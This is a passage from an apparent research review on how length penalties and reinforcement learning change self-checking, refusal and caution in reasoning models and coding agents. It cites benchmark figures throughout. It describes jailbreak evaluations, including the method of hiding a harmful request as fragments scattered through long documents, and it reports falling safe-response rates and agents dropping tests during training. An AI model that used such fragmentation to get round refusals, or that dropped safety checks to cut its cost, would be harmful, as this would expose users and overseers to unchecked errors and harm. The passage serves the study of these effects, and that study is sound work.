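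For the other measure, a language model labelled the kinds of reasoning in each response. Backtracking, or abandoning a line of work, fell from over 30% of all labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while the share for verification stayed about the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that training preserved the core reasoning behaviours, but the number of verifications can fall even when their share is stable. If a response goes from 100 labelled behaviours to 40, and verification makes up 20% of both, the number of verifications falls from 20 to 8. The number probably fell here, because a model trained with the same settings used about a third as many tokens as the original on AIME 2024.

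*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a length penalty that changes during training. The penalty applies only to the part of a response beyond a target length. It gets stronger while the average response is longer than the target and weaker once the average is shorter. Average length on AIME problems fell from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens. The count of rechecking words, such as "double-check", "re-evaluate" and "wait", fell from 9.38 to 3.62.

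These appear to be counts per response. If so, the frequency per 1,000 tokens barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.58. Words that mark a conclusion, such as "therefore", also fell by more than half, and words that mark planning fell by 70%. The penalty seems to have shortened responses overall and reduced rechecking roughly in proportion. Li, Ma and colleagues say that training reduced "excessive self-verification while preserving necessary reflective mechanisms", but the counts don't distinguish excessive checks from necessary ones.

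In an example from *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model adds 147, 264, 189 and 200, then asks itself whether it included all the numbers. It goes back through the running totals and confirms that all four are there. This check would catch a missing number but not a mistake in the addition, because it reuses the same totals. Adding the numbers again in a different order could catch both, and the model could do so without using any word on either list. "Wait" can also introduce a new method, or a remark that checks nothing. To tell useful checks from empty ones, a researcher would have to put an error in the working and see whether the check finds it.

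Response length isn't a reliable measure of the number of steps either. Pan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a length reward used fewer tokens in its correct answers on AIME 2024 (6,144 instead of 7,346) but more steps (306 instead of 253), so its steps were shorter on average. Fewer tokens need not mean fewer checks, although each check may contain less.

### What length penalties cost in accuracy

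In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with length penalties of different strengths. All the versions came from an earlier method, Efficient Reasoning, which gives longer correct answers less reward. GSM8K is a benchmark of elementary-school word problems.

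| Penalty strength | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length training | 75.9% | 709 | 85.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% | 777 | 84.2% | 30.3% |
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 628 | 82.2% | 30.7% |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 297 | 83.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.4 | 68.1% | 139 | 73.3% | 26.3% |

A mild penalty did little harm, and accuracy on GSM8K rose. But the error rate on GSM8K went from 14.8% under the mildest penalty to 31.9% under the strongest, while accuracy on the hardest problems fell by only four points. That fits the evidence that easy problems benefit most from rechecking, but lost checks may not be the whole explanation, because at 139 tokens per response the model had probably cut some of the working as well.

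Liu, Zhou and colleagues observed the trade-off during training with the same method. Accuracy on the training problems initially fell while total reward rose, as the break-even condition predicts when shorter responses add more reward than the drop in accuracy removes.

The design of the penalty matters as well as its strength. In the LASER experiments, one model was trained with a hard limit that treated any response over 8,192 tokens as wrong, and another with the basic LASER bonus. Both used about 2,900 tokens on average after training, down from about 10,200. The model with the hard limit scored 55.3% and the one with the bonus 57.1%, compared with 56.9% before training. Tightening the hard limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the score to 49.4%.

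Length penalties may reduce accuracy more in stronger models. Under LEASH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 0.8 points more accurate on four mathematics benchmarks while using 62.7% fewer tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model, which started at a much higher accuracy of 75.5%, lost 1.0 point with a target of 12,000 tokens and 5.5 points with a target of 8,000. On the AMC problems, the easiest of the four sets, the 8,000-token target raised the larger model's error rate from 6.2% to 8.9%.

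The damage can extend to other kinds of task. The 7-billion-parameter model that broke its reasoning into smaller steps fell from 31.3% to 17.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. However, a smaller model with the same length reward did not score lower on LiveCodeBench.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can shorten its reasoning without losing accuracy. The model can replace stretches of written reasoning with compressed internal states. A version trained for accuracy alone averaged 63.7% on four sets of school-level problems with about 24 reasoning tokens, while one also trained to preserve compression averaged 63.9% with about 12. A keyword count would miss any checking in the compressed stretches.

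### The case for suppressing rechecks

Length penalties also seem to leave in place many checks that find no errors. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that models trained this way often still went on to confirm work that was already correct, sometimes at greater length than before the training. Removing those passages directly might save tokens while reducing accuracy less than length penalties do.

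Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They distinguish rethinking, where a model changes its strategy, from rechecking, where it verifies an earlier result. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the result. Most rechecks were of intermediate steps, and rechecks found errors more often than the reflections Kang and colleagues studied, which came after a complete answer.

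Their method works while the model is answering and doesn't retrain it:

1. A small classifier detects a sentence that begins a recheck.
2. A search finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 from earlier runs.
3. If more than 80% of those found no error, the method inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking.

Liu, Shen and colleagues use a simpler signal, the probability of the word that opens a reflection. That probability tends to be lower when the reflection merely affirms earlier work, so they block the word "wait" whenever its probability is below a threshold. The table compares these methods with the early stopping that Kang and colleagues tested. Each figure is an average over several mathematics benchmarks, and ranges span different models.

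| Intervention | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer (Kang and colleagues) | −29.9% | −3.8 |
| Stop at the first or third answer, depending on the problem (Kang and colleagues) | −24.5% | −2.9 |
| Suppress every recheck (Long and colleagues) | −11.0% to −12.7% | −1.4 to −2.5 |
| Suppress rechecks that past cases suggest will find nothing (Long and colleagues) | −7.8% to −8.9% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
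| Block "wait" when its probability is low (Liu, Shen and colleagues) | −8.4% to −18.7% | −0.7 to +0.7 |

Selective suppression clearly did less harm than suppressing everything, which is good evidence that many rechecks were unnecessary for these problems. But the reduction of up to 20.3% that Long and colleagues highlight came from suppressing every recheck, and the selective method saved at most 16.8%. Liu, Shen and colleagues chose the threshold for each model from results on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates their figures a little.

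Targeting also helped during training. Liu, Shen and colleagues combined a mild length penalty with blocking "wait" in a quarter of the training runs. The resulting model averaged 65.7% accuracy and 3,613 tokens. The strongest length penalty alone gave a similar length, 3,592 tokens, but only 55.9% accuracy. Blocking "wait" in every run lowered accuracy to 62.3%, so even targeted suppression can be excessive.

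These methods are difficult to apply to safety checks because of how they define an unnecessary check. Long and colleagues call any recheck that confirms a correct result unnecessary. Check A finds an error in 9% of payment runs, so about 91% of its past uses would count as unnecessary, and the 80% rule would usually suppress it. Check B finds an error in fewer than 1% of runs, so the rule would suppress it almost every time. With both checks suppressed, the success rate would fall from 0.999 to about 0.90.

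The rule ignores how much harm a missed error would do. It treats an arithmetic slip and a payment to the wrong account alike, and would suppress a check for either if the check had found errors in fewer than about one in five similar cases. A higher threshold would protect more checks. But with only 30 past cases, even a rule that suppressed a check only if it had been unnecessary in all of them would suppress check B about three times in four.

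### Second looks that repeat the first mistake

Suppressing a check does little harm if the check has the same blind spots as the work it examines. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether models could fix a mistake after being told about it. Eight models had to write new trick questions of the kind psychologists use to measure reflective thinking. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and it couldn't copy a published test.

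Three language models judged each question. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself some advice and tried again. This raised the average share of valid questions from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before.

A few kinds of failure were so common that they would often recur by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced 74.7%, compared with the 85.4% observed. The difference of about 11 points suggests that mistakes persist, but much less than the 85.4% implies. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, so part of the improvement probably came from having another attempt. The judges also agreed only moderately with human graders.

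One run shows a shared blind spot. The model o4-mini chose a familiar puzzle about lily pads spreading across a pond, reasoning incorrectly that it wasn't part of the published tests. On the second attempt, it chose the same puzzle and gave the same justification. It tried to apply the rule against copying, but both attempts relied on the same false belief. Checking the puzzle against a list of published questions would have exposed the mistake.

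The models date from 2025 and the task is unusual, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems. However, the low correction rates that Kang and colleagues measured on a different task, without telling the model it was wrong, also suggest that rereading one's own reasoning is often a weak second check.

### From mathematics to rare and costly errors

Most of the rechecking in these experiments resembles check A, since the model goes over its own work using the same information. A model solving a competition problem has no database to consult. The results therefore support removing some repeated rereading, but they are much weaker evidence about checks like B, which compare the work with something outside the model's reasoning.

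Even a weak check can be worth keeping when a failure is expensive. With the higher losses in the payment example, a backup had to catch only 2% of the errors that check A missed, so the imitation-trained models' correction rate of about 5% would be enough.

Mathematics benchmarks can't show when this is true, because they count all wrong answers equally. They also don't measure whether a model with shortened reasoning still refuses dangerous requests or indicates when it can't answer a question.

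They are also too small to detect the loss of a good backup. Math500 has 500 problems, so for a model that gets about 97% of them right, the difference between two separate measurements has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Removing the original check B would lower the payment agent's success rate from 99.9% to 99.0%, which means ten times as many wrong payments. On a benchmark of that size, a 0.9-point drop could easily be mistaken for no loss of accuracy.

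## Refusal and caution after reasoning is shortened

Reasoning that adds nothing to a mathematics score could still help a model refuse a dangerous request or admit that it lacks the information to reply. Developers who shorten reasoning don't always test for this caution. *SLAT* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to penalize long stretches of highly predictable text in correct answers. This cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 8,404 to 4,176 tokens, while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 66.0% to 66.4%. The paper measured only accuracy and length, and left safety for future work. A routine check for whether a request is harmful may well be predictable text too.

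### Safety tests on models that reason briefly

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared models with shortened reasoning against the originals, using the same prompts and judges for both. Three of their tests concern caution:

- HarmBench has 400 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text, labels each response safe or unsafe.
- AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require tools and several steps. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is safer.
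- FaithEval includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. The model should recognize this.

The widest comparison uses Qwen3-8B. Two of the shortened versions come from L1, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to keep to a requested reasoning length. L1-Exact trains the model to match the requested number of tokens, and L1-Max trains it not to exceed that number.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses (HarmBench) | Harmful tasks completed (AgentHarm) | Unanswerable questions recognized (FaithEval) | Average tokens on HarmBench |
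|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 505 |
| Prompted to "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| TokenSkip, which leaves out less important tokens | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
| Preference-trained | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1-Exact gave 40 more unsafe responses than the original model. This lowered the share of safe responses by 10 percentage points, about three times the standard error for two separate measurements, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in completed agent tasks is much less certain because its standard error could be about 5 points. Llama Guard's labels are fairly reliable, matching human labels in 463 of 513 sampled cases.

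Meanwhile, L1-Exact got better at recognizing unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a knowledge test in 29 languages, rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. A developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that the model with shortened reasoning was better.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed nearly the opposite pattern under L1-Exact. Its recognition of unanswerable questions on FaithEval fell from 51.0% to 34.6%, but its rate of safe responses on HarmBench fell only from 21.5% to 20.3%. That rate was already low, and the model's HarmBench responses shortened only from 655 to 643 tokens. Its FaithEval output shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395.

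Length doesn't explain the results in general, though. Instructing Qwen3-8B to be concise made its HarmBench responses longer but still less safe. TokenSkip gave the shortest responses in the table but lost only 3.5 points of safety. Thinkless, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason at length, made another 1.5-billion-parameter model write more on FaithEval, yet the model's recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 53.2% to 36.4%. Safety also affects token counts on HarmBench, because refusals are usually short.

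Zeng and colleagues also combine safety and length into an efficiency score:

$$E = \left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^2 \left(\frac{L_0}{L}\right)^{0.5}$$

Here s and L are the shortened model's safe-response rate and average length, and s₀ and L₀ are the original's. A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. O1-Pruner, which adds a length term to the training objective, reduced the safe-response rate of QwQ-32B-Preview from 64.2% to 54.2% and halved its response length. Its score is 1.02, a small net benefit despite 40 more unsafe responses. Under this formula, halving the length makes up for losing 16% of the safe responses. This weighting is a choice, like the size of a step penalty, and may be a poor one where unsafe responses do serious harm. Zeng and colleagues also report the safety and length results separately.

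### The preference-trained version

Zeng and colleagues trained their own version to show that a model's reasoning can be shortened without losing so much caution. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They drew the pairs from two public collections of rated responses and kept only those in which the better response was also shorter, so they didn't need a separate penalty on length.

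This cut the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 94.5% to 94.8% on GSM8K and from 63.0% to 63.4% on MATH-500. The safe-response rate fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 points for L1-Exact, and the other measures of caution stayed within a point of the original.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. On HarmBench, where the safety loss occurred, the preference-trained model's responses were only 5% shorter than the original's, compared with 19% for L1-Exact. On two sets of AIME problems, its reasoning became longer and its accuracy fell by 3.3 points on each. A second model provides better evidence that brevity and safety are compatible. After the same training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 82.2% of the HarmBench requests, up from 71.5%, and its average response length fell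 from 1,378 tokens to 376. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the examples they chose.

### Lost caution and lost ability

A model can do less harm because it refuses more often or because it has become less competent. Suppose a model attempts 60% of harmful tasks and succeeds at half of those, so it completes 30%. If shortening its reasoning makes it attempt 80% but succeed at only 30% of those, it completes 24%. It now does less harm even though it has become less cautious. If a later upgrade restored its original success rate, it would complete 40% of harmful tasks, making it more dangerous than it was before its reasoning was shortened.

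*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of misleading improvement. The researchers reduced models' memory use rather than training them to reason briefly. They stored a model's parameters with less precision (quantization), removed some of the parameters (pruning), or discarded part of the model's working memory of the text so far (cache compression). They then tried two sets of 50 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and had GPT-4o rate how harmful each response was on a six-point scale.

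One kind of cache compression lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average rating on one set of jailbreaks from 2.92 to 0.78, and its AIME accuracy from 46.7% to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues counted refusals separately from failed attempts to comply, and found that the compression had reduced refusals and greatly increased failed attempts.

QwQ-32B behaved differently after one kind of quantization. Its average harmfulness rating rose from 1.24 to 1.72 on one set of jailbreaks and from 3.46 to 3.60 on the other. Its accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% on AIME. The model may have become less cautious while keeping most of its ability, but Yang and colleagues also found fewer failed attempts, so it may just have become better at complying.

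The same ambiguity affects the L1 results. AgentHarm scores depend on both willingness and ability, and L1-Exact's higher score on the knowledge test suggests that its ability may have improved. On HarmBench, a safe response can be a refusal or a failed attempt that contains nothing harmful. Counting refusals separately would show how much of the 10-point drop came from reduced caution.

### Why caution might fall

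Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The training that shortens reasoning may partly overwrite what earlier safety training stored in the model's parameters. Or shortening the reasoning may remove the model's chance to consider whether a request is harmful, and only this explanation resembles the loss of a check.

Overwriting can happen without any pressure on length. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which models became less safe after reasoning training that included no safety examples. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without any tools, made models more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available. Zeng and colleagues had no control model trained like L1 but without the length target, so they can't tell whether brevity or the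 additional training caused the drop.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning gives models room to reflect before deciding whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliance equally, was 76% to 88% across four models. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations from the same point nearly always led to the same decision. Qwen3-8B complied more often when allowed to reason, so for this model, losing room to reflect is a doubtful explanation of the HarmBench drop. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that limiting the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models made jailbreaks succeed less often, and that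 switching it off reduced their success most.

Reasoning seems to help much more when the harm is hidden. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through long documents, and asked 15 models to describe the procedure that the fragments implied. When the whole request appeared in one place, the average safety ratio, which they define as the share of responses that don't fully carry out the harmful request, was at least 95%. For fragmented requests, it was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% in 64,000-token documents.

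Fu and colleagues then raised the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Across document lengths, the safety ratio rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The share of responses in which GPT-oss-20b failed to recognize the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. The safety ratio counts failed attempts as safe, but lost ability probably doesn't explain the improvement, because more reasoning should make a model better at following the fragments, and the model could usually reconstruct harmless procedures from similar ones.

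These findings fit together if a model can recognize an openly harmful request almost immediately but has to work out what a scattered one means. Reasoning would then be essential for judging scattered requests but nearly irrelevant for open ones. HarmBench mostly contains open requests, so it could miss the cases where brief reasoning reduces caution most. However, Fu and colleagues only changed a setting on models that were already trained. A model trained to reason briefly might learn to use its remaining tokens to recognize harm.

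### Training for caution and brevity together

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, further trained L1 models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, using a reward that combined Llama Guard's safety judgement with a length penalty. Each safety prompt used in training requested a reasoning length of up to 4,000 tokens. On 60 jailbreak prompts, these models were safer than the original 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model, and safety increased with the requested length. Balaji and colleagues attribute the original model's poor safety to training only on science and mathematics.

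Longer reasoning still helped after training that rewarded safety directly. At the shortest length, 512 tokens, storing the parameters with 4 bits each lowered the rate of safe responses from 40% to 10%. This drop happened after training, so no reward or credit rule caused it. Balaji and colleagues didn't train a version for safety alone, which would have shown how much the length penalty reduced caution.

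Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared training with and without a length penalty for unanswerable questions. They used GRPO to train four models on a set of questions, about 60% of which had no definite answer, and the reward counted declining to answer those as correct. The length penalty subtracted 0.0001 from the reward for each token above a minimum length. Models became better at recognizing unanswerable questions with or without the penalty. The penalty cut the average reasoning on these questions from 1,261 tokens to 243, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 9 points, compared with 2 points without it.

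A third version used a more targeted reward, called SURE:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here a is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The reward penalizes only reasoning that continues after that point. This version also improved at recognizing unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 3 points.

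SURE would still penalize a useful second check of whether the information is really missing. If a model identifies the gap in the fourth of ten sentences, one more sentence of checking adds a penalty of about 0.018. That sentence would have to raise the chance of a correct result by about 3.6 percentage points to offset the penalty in training.

A length penalty thus needn't remove caution if the training tasks require caution and the reward depends on it. A model trained only on answerable mathematics problems has no such protection, just as the payment agent's currency check earned no reward when every training task used the same currency. This may explain why L1's 1.5-billion-parameter model got so much worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, although the two experiments used different models and methods.

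### Tracing lost caution to a missing check

The L1 comparisons show that a model can become less safe while its scores on other tests hold steady or improve, but they don't show that training removed a particular check. L1 training changes many parameters at once, and it applies a length target to the whole response without estimating what each step contributed. Quantization, pruning and cache compression don't involve reinforcement learning, so none of these results can show what counterfactual credit would do to a safety check.

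A method from Ri and colleagues could help identify a lost check. They found where a model's reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They cut the reasoning just before and just after each switch, generated 100 final responses from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. In Qwen3-8B, the reasoning switched sides an average of 1.20 times per run, but only 0.10 of those switches significantly changed the refusal rate, so most of this apparent reconsideration could disappear without affecting the decision.

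Running the same test on L1-Exact, and on a model trained the same way but without a length target, would better separate the two explanations. The length target would have removed wasted text if it mainly reduced the switches that had no effect, but it would have removed a safeguard if it also reduced the few that turned compliance into refusal.

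## Whether coding and tool-using agents check less as training proceeds

A coding agent can test its program by running it, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the code. This makes the test more like check B in the payment example than a reasoning model's rereading is.

Three research groups counted agents' checks early and late in reinforcement learning. Agents tested less late in training in one case and more in the other two. All three groups rewarded a run only for passing the task's tests and didn't penalize extra steps. None estimated the credit of individual steps, so the results show how ordinary outcome rewards affect checking, not how counterfactual credit would.

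### One fall and two rises

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, making two passes through 1,058 tasks. The agent ran tests an average of 2.87 times per run during the first ten updates of the first pass and 1.58 times during the first ten updates of the second, a fall of 45%. Each average covers 3,680 runs, so chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the difference.

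The average also fell in two other configurations. With written advice on repair strategies, it fell from 3.16 to 1.78, or 44%. With the advice and extra tools, it fell from 2.83 to 1.21, or 57%, even though the tools included one for running checks and the harness reminded the agent when checks were missing. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained each configuration only once and say the figures "do not establish the cause of the decline". Three similar falls make a chance result less likely, but all three configurations used the same model and the same tasks in the same order.

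*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model on 2,699 repair tasks and compared 420 runs from the start of training with 420 from the end. The agent ran the test suite in 85.0% of runs at the start and 93.6% at the end. It reread a file after editing it in 73.6% of runs at the start and 98.1% at the end, and reproduced the reported failure before editing in 6.7% and 11.2%. These figures come from one training run with one harness, OpenHands SDK.

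Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report the other rise in *CodeMidas*. They removed working functions from open-source projects and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model to write them again. The number of different verification commands the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per run. It also rose on three benchmarks not used in training: from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro, from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench and from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench.

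| | *Training the Whole Agent* | *LEGO-RL* | *CodeMidas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
| Reward | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Penalty on steps | None | None | None |
| Division by the standard deviation | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on a training run | 60 turns, about 65,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 500 turns, about 524,000 tokens |
| Choice of tasks | Random, after removing tasks solved in four out of four attempts | Solved in one to three of four attempts by another model | Solved in some attempts but not all by another model |
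| What the researchers counted | Test executions per run | Share of runs with at least one use of the test suite | Different verification commands after the last edit |
| Change | −45% | +8.6 points | +25% |

### Three different counts

The three measures could move in different directions for the same agent. Suppose an agent at first runs one test three times, and later runs two different tests once each, which is probably better. The number of test executions falls from three to two, the number of different test commands rises from one to two, and the share of runs with a test stays at 100%.

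*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that rerun the same tests without having changed the code. Some reruns had a purpose, because the earlier output was cut off or unclear. In other cases the result was already clear and the agent was stuck. The fall that Tang, Tao and colleagues measured could include many of these needless reruns, and losing them would do no harm.

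The rise in *LEGO-RL* has a different weakness, which is that runs also grew from an average of 46.6 turns to 83.1, giving the agent more opportunities to test. If the chance of running the test suite in any one turn had stayed the same, about 97% of the longer runs would have included it, compared with the 93.6% observed. By the same crude calculation, the agent would have reread an edited file in 91% of runs, compared with the 98.1% observed. Longer runs could therefore account for the whole rise in test-suite use, but not the whole rise in rereading, which is usually the weaker kind of check. However, Du and colleagues also report that agents ran test suites more frequently in both harnesses where they analysed tool use.

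*CodeMidas* counts only checks made after the last edit. This excludes most checks that found a problem, because the agent normally edits the code again in response. The remaining checks mostly confirmed that the work was right or gave a warning that the agent didn't act on. A method that deletes steps and replays the run would label nearly all of them redundant, since the submitted code would be the same without them. These checks still became more frequent during training. An agent can't tell in advance which test will find an error, so when training makes it more likely to test, it also runs more tests that find nothing.

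### Possible reasons for the difference

Tang, Tao and colleagues used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, no step penalty and no division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues did the same but got opposite results, so none of those features alone can explain the difference. More likely causes are differences in the models, tasks, limits on each run and ways of counting.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) shows how agents can check less over training because they make fewer mistakes. Its agents write programs with proofs and submit them to software that verifies the proofs. Over training, episodes became shorter, and in three of four training runs more of them succeeded on the first submission. The agents could still use a check when they needed it, and they became better at responding to failure. They gave up after a failed submission in at least 9% of cases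 early in training, but almost never did so late in training.

Fewer errors are unlikely to be the main reason checking fell in *Training the Whole Agent*. Across the plain GRPO training, all eight runs failed in 50.9% of groups, so the agent still had plenty of errors to find. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose only from 42.2% to 47.8%. Du and colleagues' agent improved slightly more on the same benchmark, from 64.0% to 70.4%, yet its checking increased.

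A more plausible explanation is that many of the tests couldn't distinguish correct code from faulty code. *ExecCritic* (2026) found that tests written by Qwen3.5-35B distinguished the faulty code from the correct repair 22.2% of the time before the model was trained specifically on writing tests, and 62.2% of the time afterward. A 9-billion-parameter model probably doesn't start out writing better tests than the 35B model did.

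Rewarding correct code doesn't seem to improve the tests much. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised the share of tasks solved from 35.2% to 39.6%, but verification precision rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%. Even a small disadvantage could lead training to drop a test that can't expose an error.

But some of the tests that the 9-billion-parameter agent stopped running were probably useful. When Tang, Tao and colleagues changed the harness to run related tests automatically, the pass rate rose by a relative 6.3%. The agent also had limited opportunity to learn which tests were useful, because every run failed in half of the groups, and in those groups a good test got no more credit than a pointless one. Du and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues, avoided many such groups by selecting tasks that another model could sometimes solve.

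The turn limit may have caused the disadvantage. The plain GRPO agent used an average of 52 turns out of a maximum of 60, so at least three in five runs took more than 40. An extra test could easily have used up a turn the agent needed to finish and submit its repair. Agents in the other two studies had far more room. In *LEGO-RL*, the average run took 83 turns by the end of training.

The pressure from this limit may have been weaker than it sounds. The paper does not count runs that hit a limit as eligible for policy updates, so an unfinished run would have contributed nothing to training rather than being penalized as a failure. If the agent already had a correct repair, hitting the limit lost it the credit for a success, which discourages late tests on promising runs. If the repair was wrong, hitting the limit avoided the penalty for a failure, which encourages the agent to keep going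 on hopeless runs.

The configuration with the extra tools offers more direct evidence of pressure from the turn limit. Its harness warned the agent when 30, 12 and 5 turns remained, telling it to narrow its investigation and leave time for a focused check and submission. Testing fell most in this configuration. When Tang, Tao and colleagues later reworded the reminder to say that focused tests were still worthwhile, the pass rate rose by 3.5% in relative terms. The original wording may have led the agent to skip useful tests, but with 184 runs on each side, the increase could easily be due to chance.

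The combination of turn limits and low-value tests is therefore the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. An experiment could train the same model under limits of 60 and 150 turns and count only the tests that can expose an error. The answer also matters for how agents behave after training. Tang, Tao and colleagues gave the finished agent 150 turns in evaluation, but their test counts come from the training runs, so they don't show whether it kept skipping tests when it had time to run them.

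In *CodeMidas*, checks may have become more frequent because they helped runs succeed. Ye and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same version of the agent. Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The project's own tests for the missing function had been removed, so the agent often had to write a check to get any evidence that its code worked. If the checks caused the difference, an ordinary outcome reward would make them more frequent. But a stuck agent may never get as far as writing a check, so part of the difference could be due to how well the run was already going.

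### Fewer tests without worse results

An experiment that changes how much agents test can separate these possibilities better than a comparison of existing runs. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that either encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Computation changed substantially for three of the models.

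Models also differ widely in how often they write tests when they can choose whether to. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. All three were among the leading models in December 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

GPT-5.2 may check its work more than these results show. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with names that marked them as tests, so an agent could run the project's existing tests or a one-line command without adding to the count. Many of the files they did count weren't strict checks. They contained more statements that printed a value for the agent to read than assertions that would fail if the value was wrong.

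The number of tests in a run can also reflect how hard the task is. Among runs with new test files, agents ran those files 6.45 times on unsolved issues and 4.82 times on solved ones. Ye and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *CodeMidas*, where they removed the effect of difficulty by comparing runs of the same task. A developer who compared successful and failed runs without accounting for difficulty might conclude that testing does harm.

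The prompt experiment has the same limits as the mathematics benchmarks. Losing a backup as good as check B would leave only four or five more issues unsolved out of 500, well within the range that Chen and colleagues observed, and every unsolved issue lowers the benchmark score equally.

An agent can check less and judge better if it chooses its checks well. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge model that decides whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task, and that can send a probe to inspect the result if it is unsure. A trained judge attempted 25% fewer probes than one that had only received instructions, yet its verdicts matched the true outcomes more often, by 4.2 percentage points in the first half of the agent's training and 3.2 in the second. More than half of the reduction was in failed attempts, which could not have provided any evidence.

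Most of the evidence on how checking changes during training comes from small open models. Chen and colleagues measured commercial models only after training, so their figures can't show whether training made those models test more or less.

### A penalty on confirmation calls

Developers who penalize tool calls deliberately try to reduce some kinds of checking. For the financial assistant described earlier, Liu uses this efficiency score:

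$$R_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n - n^*}{n^*}\right)$$

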